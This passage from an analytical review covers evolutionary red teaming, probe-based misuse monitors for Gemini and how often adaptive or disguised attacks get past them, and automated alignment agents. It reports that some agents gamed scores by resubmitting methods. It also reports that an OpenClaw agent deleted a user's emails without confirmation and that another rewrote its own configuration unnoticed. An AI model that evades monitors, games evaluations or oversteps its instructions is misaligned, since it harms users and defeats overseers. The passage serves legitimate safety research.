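Later work still aims for variety, but not all of it keeps the grid. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, use the approach to generate attackers as well as prompts. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) drops the predefined categories and the quality-diversity score. It groups prompts into "species" by how similar their text is, and uses a network of connections to determine which prompts can combine. Researchers therefore don't have to list the kinds of attack in advance, but two prompts with different wording may still exploit the same weakness.

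Interest in varied attacks also comes from outside quality-diversity research, and some researchers have achieved varied red teaming without MAP-Elites. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) lists methods that train an attacking model by reinforcement learning and reward it for novelty or for differing from its past attempts. It argues for tracking the distribution of attacks alongside their success rate, since repeated training on a narrow set of outputs can eliminate the rare ones.

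In the Google DeepMind study *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared adaptive red teaming with plain repetition. They gave an attacking model up to ten turns to get past a monitor and let it learn from its failures. Repeating the first attempt independently worked better than using the extra turns. When they then showed the attacker a few random successes and failures from other runs, much as an archive would, it beat repetition, but by a negligible margin. The test measured success on individual requests, so an archive could still be better at covering many kinds of failure. They also used AlphaEvolve to improve this automated red teaming.

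### Activation probes for Gemini

That study is mainly about detecting cyber-misuse. A company can have a second language model check every request, but this is expensive. Kramár and colleagues estimate that an activation probe, a small classifier that uses numbers the main model has already computed, costs less than a ten-thousandth as much.

Probes trained on short prompts often fail on long ones. A typical probe scores every token and averages the scores. As an invented example, suppose all tokens have equal weight, the ten tokens of a harmful request score 5 each, every other token scores −1, and the probe raises an alarm when the average is above zero. In a prompt of 20 tokens, the average is (50 − 10)/20 = 2, so the probe detects the request. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is (50 − 990)/1000 = −0.94, so the probe misses it. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight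 more heavily, but enough harmless text can still pull its score below the threshold.

Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this problem but makes false positives more likely on long harmless prompts, because any one of their many tokens could score high. Kramár and colleagues designed a compromise by hand, a probe that computes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages.

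They also gave AlphaEvolve a plain attention probe as its starting program and let it generate and test about 2,500 designs. Each design was trained on short prompts, but the evaluator also measured errors on some long ones. Early in the run, AlphaEvolve independently arrived at taking the highest score. The final design uses both the highest and the lowest values and adds learned gates that strengthen or weaken parts of the signal.

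To compare designs, the study combines results from nine test sets into one weighted error. Let $M$ be the average share of attacks missed, $H$ the average false-alarm rate on harmless security questions that resemble attacks, and $O$ the average false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic. The published totals match

$$E = \frac{5M + 2H + 50O}{57}$$

to within rounding. False alarms on ordinary traffic count the most because nearly all requests are harmless. For AlphaEvolve's final design, $M$ is 17.1 percent, $H$ is 6.0 percent and $O$ is 0.9 percent, which gives about 2.5 percent. A low weighted error is therefore compatible with missing many attacks. This probe missed almost a third of those that unfold over several turns of conversation.

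| Classifier | Weighted error | Attacks missed in long prompts | Known jailbreaks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe (baseline) | 3.53% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Hand-designed window probe | 2.64% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| AlphaEvolve's final probe | 2.53% | 4.8% | 11.3% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 2.38% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
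| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 2.04% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 0.7% |

AlphaEvolve's probe improved on its starting point almost entirely by catching attacks in long prompts. It did worse than the baseline on known jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training.

The error rates of 2.53 and 2.64 percent are statistically tied. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and resampled the results. The hand-designed probe beat AlphaEvolve's 51 percent of the time, and AlphaEvolve's beat the attention baseline more than 96 percent of the time. Another version of the hand-designed probe, which takes the highest score when in use, had an error rate of 2.50 percent but with much more uncertainty.

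Even the advantage over the baseline depends on the weights. Kramár and colleagues originally gave missed attacks a weight of 1, which they later raised to 5. With the original weights, AlphaEvolve's probe has an error of 0.96 percent, the attention baseline 0.94 and the hand-designed probe 0.88. They sensibly changed the weights because the old ones led to very high miss rates. AlphaEvolve was at some disadvantage in both comparisons because it ran early in the project and optimised a different combination of errors. The researchers suspect that a new run with the final training data would do better.

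AlphaEvolve closed about half the gap between the baseline and a perfect probe by the search's own measure, but 28 percent on the final test. Kramár and colleagues think some of the early gains in the run came from lucky random starting points, and they reduced the noise by training each candidate several times.

A conceptually simpler solution was to train the ordinary attention probe on long prompts too. This gave the lowest error of any probe but cost 22 times as much to train, because the data no longer fit in the chips' memory. That factor doesn't include AlphaEvolve's search or the work of preparing it, which Kramár and colleagues describe as a large overhead. A company that trains one probe and runs it on all its traffic might find the extra training affordable, but someone testing thousands of designs would not.

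People on the same team designed a probe that was just as good, so the best result would have been about as good without AlphaEvolve. But AlphaEvolve did automate a piece of safety research that otherwise took expert work. The study doesn't include a search without the archive, so it can't show whether repeated sampling from Gemini would also have found the idea of taking the highest score.

Google has deployed probes against cyber-misuse in public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues say their findings "informed" that deployment, but they don't say which design Google chose or whether it included AlphaEvolve's. The "selected probe" in their paper is the hand-designed one, which they selected for further experiments. In the best-performing combination, that probe decides the clear cases and passes about 8 percent of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower measured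 error than either classifier alone, though the error bars are wide. Kramár and colleagues also report that a combination of probe and Flash can beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. In their 2026 update, Novikov and colleagues list safety mitigations for frontier models among AlphaEvolve's uses, but they don't name a deployed design either.

None of these designs reliably stops determined attackers. AlphaEvolve's probe missed 28 percent of the attacks that another language model had disguised. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and they cite work arguing that this may be impossible.

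### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gave AI agents much more freedom than AlphaEvolve, which could change only the design of a probe. The study, from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, covers ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on small open models, with about 30 minutes on one graphics processor per attempt. The methods could not rely on copying the behaviour of a stronger model.

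Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. If $s$ is the trained model's score on a benchmark, $s_0$ is the score before training and 1 is perfect, the share of the gap closed is

$$c = \frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0}.$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. Suppose a method closes 75, 60 and 20 percent of the gap on three benchmarks. The ordinary average is 52 percent, but the geometric mean is $(0.75 \times 0.6 \times 0.2)^{1/3} \approx 0.45$, or 45 percent. If the last figure fell to zero, the geometric mean would too, so a method can't succeed by fixing one benchmark and ignoring the rest. The evaluator also rejected methods that significantly reduced mathematics, knowledge or instruction-following scores.

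For all ten failures, the top method improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and nearly always reduced the failure in Petri, a tool that tests a model through simulated conversations. These checks make it unlikely that the agents had only learned to score well on the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues published their code and benchmarks, so other groups can repeat the experiments on open models. Outsiders can't repeat the main cyber-misuse tests on Gemini, although Kramár and colleagues also tried their probe designs on an open model with public datasets.

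The comparison with human researchers is weaker. Anthropic's summary, *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20 percent. The 28 human researchers, all experienced, had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't revise it after seeing results. The agents' figure is also inflated because it is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison for these reasons. The result shows what repeated attempts can achieve when an agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

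The main system did not use quality-diversity search, and it was at most partly open-ended because the benchmarks stayed fixed. The agents shared a forum and a leaderboard with the code of earlier attempts, so they could build on good methods, as an evolutionary search does. But the leaderboard ranked methods only by score, and nothing rewarded novelty or kept weaker methods because they were different.

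The agents' ideas were quite uniform. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power-seeking, 95 percent used the same general technique, preference optimisation. The variety of methods stayed level or fell slightly as scores rose. Starting five agents from different human ideas didn't help either.

Chen and colleagues tested novelty directly in two additional runs, where an agent could try a method only if a language model judged it novel enough. Benchmark scores matched or beat those of the ordinary runs. In the Petri tests, the novel method did much better on power-seeking and worse on sycophancy. Two runs are too few to show whether requiring novelty helps, and a novelty filter is cruder than an archive, which also preserves good solutions of different kinds.

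Other parts of the system seemed to matter more. In tests on sycophancy, removing the forum reduced the share of the gap closed from 23.3 to 17.1 percent, and removing the literature review reduced it from 29.4 to 20.7 percent. Each condition ran only once, and the complete system's score differed between the two comparisons by about as much as the forum's apparent effect. Using varied benchmarks also mattered, because methods the agents developed against a single benchmark did not generalise.

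The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those cases an agent had resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. The monitor also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so it may share some of the agents' blind spots. Researchers at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, describe similar problems in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*. Their agents occasionally cheated openly when told to raise a score, and the scores often didn't measure what the task was meant to achieve.

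Such problems are harder to catch when no benchmark exists. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that optimisation will concentrate an agent's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to notice them, and that agents with the same weights and training data will tend to make the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research without a benchmark. They titled the first version of their paper *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the later title drops "Reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures.

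In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best dataset, with only about 2,400 examples, raised the model's Petri score to 65 percent. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's usual alignment training, scored 72 percent. Sonnet had used Petri scores to choose among its attempts, so the 65 percent is probably somewhat too high.

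## Arguments about the balance between capability and safety

Google has used the same search system to shorten Gemini's training and to design misuse detectors, and both effects have been small so far. Most of the disagreement about open-endedness concerns systems not yet built. Some researchers expect open-endedness to lead to superhuman AI, some expect it to make AI harder to control, and several people who developed these methods expect both.

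### The optimistic case

*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) contrasted two ways of building general AI. In the "manual AI approach", researchers invent the components of intelligence one at a time and then have to fit them together. An AI-generating algorithm would instead learn how to produce general AI. It would have to learn the neural network's design and the learning algorithm, and generate the environments in which the learning takes place. POET and the environment-design methods that followed it are attempts at generating the environments.

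Clune's main precedent is Darwinian evolution, a simple algorithm that produced human intelligence. He also pointed to a trend in machine learning for learned solutions to replace hand-designed ones. Neither argument establishes how much computation his approach would need. Evolution had a whole planet and billions of years, and a search that needed close to that much computation would not be fast. Clune claimed only that his approach might be the fastest path, and he thought either it or hand design could succeed first. Today's frontier systems learned mostly from human writing, which evolution didn't have. By 2022 Clune was also recommending learning from human data, and Hughes and colleagues quote him on "standing on the shoulders of giant human datasets".

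Hughes and colleagues make a stronger claim than Clune's, that open-endedness is essential to superhuman AI. Their argument has five steps:

1. A superhuman intelligence can, by definition, do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match.
2. People and societies gain new knowledge through open-ended invention, so a superhuman system must be capable of it as well.
3. A model trained on a fixed dataset isn't open-ended, and good training data may soon run out, so scaling alone will plateau.
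4. A dataset that taught open-ended discovery could exist in principle, but nobody could collect it efficiently in advance, because people seldom record how ideas develop.
5. Language models have absorbed human judgements about what is interesting, which earlier open-ended systems lacked, so the fastest route is to combine the two.

Hughes and colleagues' claim that a superhuman system must be able to make discoveries doesn't imply that any particular method will produce such a system. They count AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as open-ended for human players, and it improved by playing against itself, without an archive kept for variety. The claim could therefore be true even if novelty search, archives and regret-based curricula add nothing to frontier systems. The case for those methods depends on the predictions about efficiency in the last three steps of the argument. Developers now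 train models on the models' own attempts at generated tasks, as the argument would suggest, but most of that training is ordinary reinforcement learning.

The claim that open-endedness is "essential" is also weaker than it seems, because open-endedness depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues give the example of someone who reads increasingly complex Wikipedia articles and finds the series open-ended until her memory is full. They accept that a model trained on fixed data can look open-ended to people for the same reason, if it covers a broad enough range of subjects.

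They also argue that researchers should pursue safety and open-endedness "in tandem", because the right safety methods may depend on how the system works. Part of this argument follows from their definition of open-endedness. If people can no longer understand what a system produces, they can't oversee it or learn from it, and a system they can't learn from is no longer open-ended for them. Likewise, a system that explores all of mathematics without guidance could end up producing obscure theorems, which would make it useless as well as hard to steer. Since they expect some problems to be unforeseeable, they want safety measures that adapt to failures and become stronger because of them.

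Usefulness and safety overlap only partly. Learnability covers only the features the observer chose to predict, so engineers might get steadily better at predicting how fast an evolved program will run and learn nothing about its security holes. Hughes and colleagues also note that a superhuman system, with fewer memory limits than people, might still judge itself open-ended after people no longer did. They say that human observers have to come first for safety purposes.

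### The cautionary case

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman asked in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) whether anyone can predictably control the creativity of an open-ended system. Clune co-created MAP-Elites and Lehman co-created novelty search, so this warning comes from people who want the methods to succeed.

Open-ended search is difficult to control because it relies on stepping stones, which are strange or poor solutions kept because they might lead to useful ones. A safety filter has to accept or reject these solutions before anyone knows what they will lead to. A strict filter will discard some that would have led to valuable results, while a loose one will keep some that lead to harmful results. In ordinary optimisation, a developer who dislikes the results can rewrite the objective, but novelty search works by not having one.

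Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, the retitled version of their position paper for the 2026 ICML conference, expand these concerns into seven risks. One of their main points is that a safety check goes out of date. Let $h(A)$ be the harm an artifact does and $M_t$ what the observer has learned by time $t$. The estimated risk is

$$R_t(A) = \mathbb{E}[h(A) \mid M_t],$$

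and a check fails to carry over to later artifacts if

$$\exists\, t<t'<t^*:\quad R_t(A_{t'}) \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad R_t(A_{t^*}) > \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the highest acceptable risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and a system writes software tools. If next week's tool has an estimated risk of 0.02 and next year's has 0.3, approving the first is no reason to approve the second. But both estimates use what the observer knows at time $t$, so in this case she already expects the later tool to be too dangerous and could stop the system. The formula leaves out the more worrying case, in which the later tool looks harmless in advance and isn't.

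Sheth and colleagues derive unpredictability from the definition of open-endedness, which requires that there always be a later artifact the observer considered less likely. The inference is valid, but a surprising artifact need not be harmful. A system that composed ever stranger chess problems would be unpredictable in this sense. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone, because it also requires some notion of human values. How dangerous an open-ended system is therefore depends on what it produces and what it is allowed to do.

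Their argument about misalignment doesn't rely on the formula. Developers usually check a system's behaviour against the objective they gave it, but an open-ended system may have no fixed objective. Its values come from whatever the process selects for, and the results can be unexpected. For example, evolution selected for reproductive success, and humans ended up with a taste for sugar. Agents that each behave well can also cause harm together.

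Some of the other risks that Sheth and colleagues describe are less convincing. They claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety must make the third worse, but they don't prove it. A better evaluator could make a search safer without slowing or narrowing it. Their example of wasted resources is FunSearch, which needed about a million iterations to find a useful rule for packing bins, but its successor, AlphaEvolve, needs far fewer.

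The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Hughes and colleagues want safety research to proceed alongside development. Sheth and colleagues say in their statement of position that safety must come before further development, but their title refers only to deployment, and they tell critics that they don't want to constrain development broadly. The two positions are compatible if Sheth and colleagues mean deployment, but if they mean development, the two sides disagree about whether anyone should build more capable open-ended systems while the safety methods are unfinished.

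### Observed and predicted hazards

Sheth and colleagues support their warning with several recent incidents, most involving OpenClaw, an autonomous agent that people can connect to their accounts. One user had told it to ask for confirmation before acting. When its working memory filled up, the software compressed the conversation and lost that instruction. The agent began deleting the user's emails, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. In another reported case, an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks.

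These failures reportedly happened, but neither agent was open-ended in the defined sense. Any assistant that works for a long time with limited memory could lose an instruction. The configuration case is closer to the predicted problem, because the agent changed the text that was supposed to guide it. Sheth and colleagues themselves call such cases "precursor dynamics". They also cite an audit that found 512 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw's registry of add-on skills, which is evidence that the product grew faster than its security, as ordinary software often has.

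A better-documented hazard of evolutionary search is that candidates exploit flaws in the evaluator. This happened with both the Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve, though people found the exploits during experiments. Reinforcement learning has the same weakness, so the hazard comes from optimising an imperfect score and doesn't require open-endedness.

The most serious risks are still predictions. They include a search that discovers a dangerous biological agent, AI agents that behave well individually but come to behave harmfully as a group, and research that moves too fast for institutions to respond. Sheth and colleagues cite a study of MoltBook, a large community of AI agents, which found that the agents' behaviour drifted over time, but drift isn't necessarily harmful. The lack of worse incidents is weak evidence that fully open-ended systems are safe, because they aren't yet widely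 used.

### Capabilities externalities and differential progress

Safety research has a capabilities externality when it also makes AI systems more capable in general. People who worry about these side effects want to judge research by how much it advances safety relative to capability, and they call a shift in that balance toward safety differential progress.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) turns this into a checklist for researchers. One question is whether the work helps with general goals such as efficiency, optimisation, planning, recursive self-improvement or "open-ended goals". AlphaEvolve fits several of these. But the list also includes helpfulness and following clear instructions, so much safety work would fit some of them too. In the checklist, a match counts against a project but is not decisive. *X-Risk Analysis* also rejects the idea that researchers must advance capabilities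 to advance safety, because recent progress has already given them plenty to work on.

A simple formula makes the idea of differential progress more concrete. Let $\Delta s$ be a method's effect on a safety score, $\Delta c$ its effect on a capability score, and $\beta$ the number of safety points that models normally gain with each point of capability. Then differential progress is

$$D = \Delta s - \beta\,\Delta c.$$

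Suppose $\beta = 2$. A method that adds 5 points of safety and 1 of capability has $D = 3$. Another that adds 8 points of safety and 4 of capability has $D = 0$, because a model with 4 more points of capability would have gained those 8 points of safety anyway.

Critics doubt that researchers can neatly separate safety from capabilities. *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that advances in safety almost always bring powerful AI closer. Interpretability, for example, helps developers understand their models and so build better ones. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, a LessWrong post, considers deliberately speeding up the capabilities that safety research most needs, such as conceptual reasoning. It also raises the objection that the problems holding back alignment often hold back capabilities too.

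The extent to which safety work speeds up capabilities can also be too small to matter. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 percent of AI researchers work on safety and that their work speeds up capabilities a fifth as much as direct capabilities work would. They then add about 1 percent to the pace of the field. Abandoning useful safety projects to avoid that speedup would give up a lot of safety for a short delay. This reasoning applies to a red-teaming study, but it has little bearing on evolutionary code search, because most documented uses of that method are not safety projects.

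### Safetywashing

Any measure of differential progress needs a safety score that doesn't simply rise with capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether popular safety benchmarks meet that condition. The title of their paper, *Safetywashing*, is their term for presenting capability gains as safety gains.

They put the scores of each model on 12 capability benchmarks into a matrix $B$ and rescaled each benchmark to the same mean and variance. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction $PC_1$ along which the models differ most. A model's capabilities score is

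$$\text{score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i,$$

a weighted sum that gives more weight to the benchmarks that best separate the models. For the 26 chat models, this one number accounted for about 71 percent of the variation across benchmarks.

Next, they computed the Spearman correlation between the capabilities score and each safety benchmark. This measure uses only the models' ranks. If $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are $n$ models without ties, the correlation is

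$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 4 on safety, the squared differences in rank add up to 2 and the correlation is $1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
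|---|---|---|
| Questions on long texts, used in research on supervising AI | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Conversation that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Confidence that matches accuracy | RMS calibration error | 0.20 |
| Resisting jailbreaks refined by a language model | TAP | −0.43 |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
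| Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability, so a company could improve its safety scores on them by training a larger model. But more capable models were no better at resisting jailbreaks, and they contained more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. These results favour two of the safety uses of search described earlier. Rainbow Teaming searches for failures that greater capability didn't remove, and misuse detectors become more necessary as models contain more dangerous knowledge. In the Rainbow Teaming experiment, fine-tuning also made one model much safer while its general scores fell slightly, which counts as differential progress.

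Readers raised several objections in the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a LessWrong summary of the study. One commenter, shash42, pointed out that the correlations describe the history of AI models more than the benchmarks. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so the two can rise together without one causing the other. A researcher could also lower a correlation by choosing models with extra safety training. In reply, adamk agreed that the correlations aren't causal and depend on the choice of models and benchmarks, but defended them as a practical starting point for finding the problems that will persist as models grow.

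Another commenter, nostalgebraist, asked why the study emphasised correlation when the size of the change matters too. Suppose safety scores correlate perfectly with capability but rise only from 60 to 62. A developer could hardly claim a big safety advance by using a larger model, and a targeted method that added 20 points would stand out. In the formula for differential progress, $\beta$ is small despite the high correlation. adamk agreed that the variation in scores is a more natural way to make this point.

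Later studies have tested related claims, although none of those discussed here repeats the full calculation on newer models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. It measured capability by combining MMLU with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that Ren and colleagues had examined as a safety benchmark. This measure correlated at 0.60 with success on ordinary agent tasks and at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. With 40 models, the second correlation weakened to −0.16, but the uncertainty is too large to be sure the change is real.

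For resistance to jailbreaks, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.08 across 21 models and 0.34 across 41. Both are low by the 0.4 standard. The 2024 study also found a low correlation, but with the opposite sign. Small sets of models can be misleading. Across seven models, safety scores on two of the benchmarks appeared to conflict, with a correlation of −0.64, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. Ren and colleagues tested 26 chat models, so their moderate correlations are much less certain than their extreme ones.

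The choice of metric matters as well. One benchmark in the 2026 study, R-Judge, asks a model whether recorded agent actions are unsafe and reports an F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct. If a share $\pi$ of the cases is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" scores

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}.$$

With $\pi = 0.527$ this is 0.69, higher than the scores of five real models that could tell some safe cases from unsafe ones.

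Safety may not be a single property that a formula can weigh against capability. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed eight safety benchmarks and found that one underlying factor explained only 47 percent of the variation between models, while three explained 77 percent. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless requests that look harmful. Training a model to refuse can therefore raise one safety score and lower another. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks and reports that capability benchmarks with the same label rank models similarly, whereas safety benchmarks with the same label do not. This doesn't mean the safety benchmarks are bad, since concepts such as fairness or honesty may have several parts.

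### One search system, two uses

AlphaEvolve makes the problem of comparison concrete. It reduced Gemini's training time by 1 percent, and one of its probes lowered the weighted error in detecting cyber-misuse by one percentage point. Subtracting one from the other gives zero, but that doesn't mean the two effects cancel out. A percentage of training time and a percentage point of error are different quantities, and to combine them one would need

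$$\text{net benefit} = v_s\,\Delta E - v_c\,\Delta T.$$

Here $\Delta E$ is the fall in error, $\Delta T$ is the saving in training time, $v_s$ is the harm from each point of error, and $v_c$ is the harm from each percent of faster training. Suppose two people agree that $v_s = 3$. One thinks faster training is dangerous and sets $v_c = 10$, which gives −7. The other thinks it is beneficial and sets $v_c = -5$, which gives +8. They can disagree about whether AlphaEvolve made the world safer even if they agree on every measurement.

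The safety measurement is uncertain too, because even the sign of $\Delta E$ depends on how much weight missed attacks get relative to false alarms. The probe also prevents harm only if Google deploys it and someone attempts an attack, whereas the faster code saves time in every training run that uses it.

Some comparisons don't require a common value.

| Question | Faster training code | Misuse probe |
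|---|---|---|
| Has Google adopted it? | Yes, for training Gemini | Google uses probes, but hasn't said whether this design is among them |
| How much later would Google have had something as good? | Possibly weeks or months, the time such tuning took by hand | Probably no later, since the same team designed an equally good probe |
| How much effort did it take? | Days of tuning, with the preparation time undisclosed | About 2,500 candidate designs and a large setup cost |

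Judged by adoption and delay, the capability use clearly did more. But this compares only two projects, and Google chose what to publish about both. Google could provide more informative evidence by reporting what share of AlphaEvolve runs and computing time across the company went to safety each year. That would show how it uses the tool, although a large share could still do little to improve safety.

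AlphaEvolve gives only limited support to either side of the argument about open-endedness. It helped with both training and misuse detection, but progress on one didn't depend on progress on the other. That is a weaker link between capability and safety than the joint development Hughes and colleagues have in mind. The hazards that Sheth and colleagues describe were unlikely to appear, because people kept the evaluator fixed, limited what AlphaEvolve could change and checked the results. A good safety record under those conditions is little evidence about the safety of a system that sets its own goals.

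### Later gains and lost safety tools

People who favour caution can reply that today's small gains may not predict later ones. If the feedback between AlphaEvolve and Gemini strengthens quickly, safety research that waits for larger gains will start too late. Optimists can also argue that gains may grow, citing Hughes and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 that perhaps only a few steps remained before language models could become open-ended.

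The argument that these methods may improve applies to almost any technique with a small effect, so it needs a reason to expect improvement from these methods in particular. Better language models are one such reason, but they also help simple repeated sampling. Automated search could therefore become very important even if keeping archives and rewarding novelty contribute little to it. The case for early caution would be much stronger if a search found a design that made a frontier model more capable, or if a system began to choose its own goals and evaluators.

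The best reply to the call for caution is that caution could mean losing safety tools. Sheth and colleagues accept much of this argument and suggest using open-ended methods for red teaming, for automating interpretability and for building overseers that evolve along with the system they watch. So far, though, most of the existing tools have close substitutes, such as hand-designed probes and red-teaming prompts that a model writes from scratch.

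A substitute is harder to think of when the system under test is itself open-ended. A fixed set of tests can't cover the new kinds of artifact the system later produces, so the tests would have to keep changing too. An evolving overseer might be able to update them, but nobody has shown that one works, and it could become unpredictable in the same ways as the system it oversees.

How much useful work safety restrictions would prevent depends on what they cover. Sheth and colleagues propose isolating risky systems from the outside world, limiting how much each artifact may differ from the last, and applying stricter rules in science and robotics than in art and games. Under these rules, researchers could still search for jailbreaks in an isolated copy of a model with little change to their methods. A restriction on developing any open-ended systems would also prevent them from building and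 testing evolving overseers.
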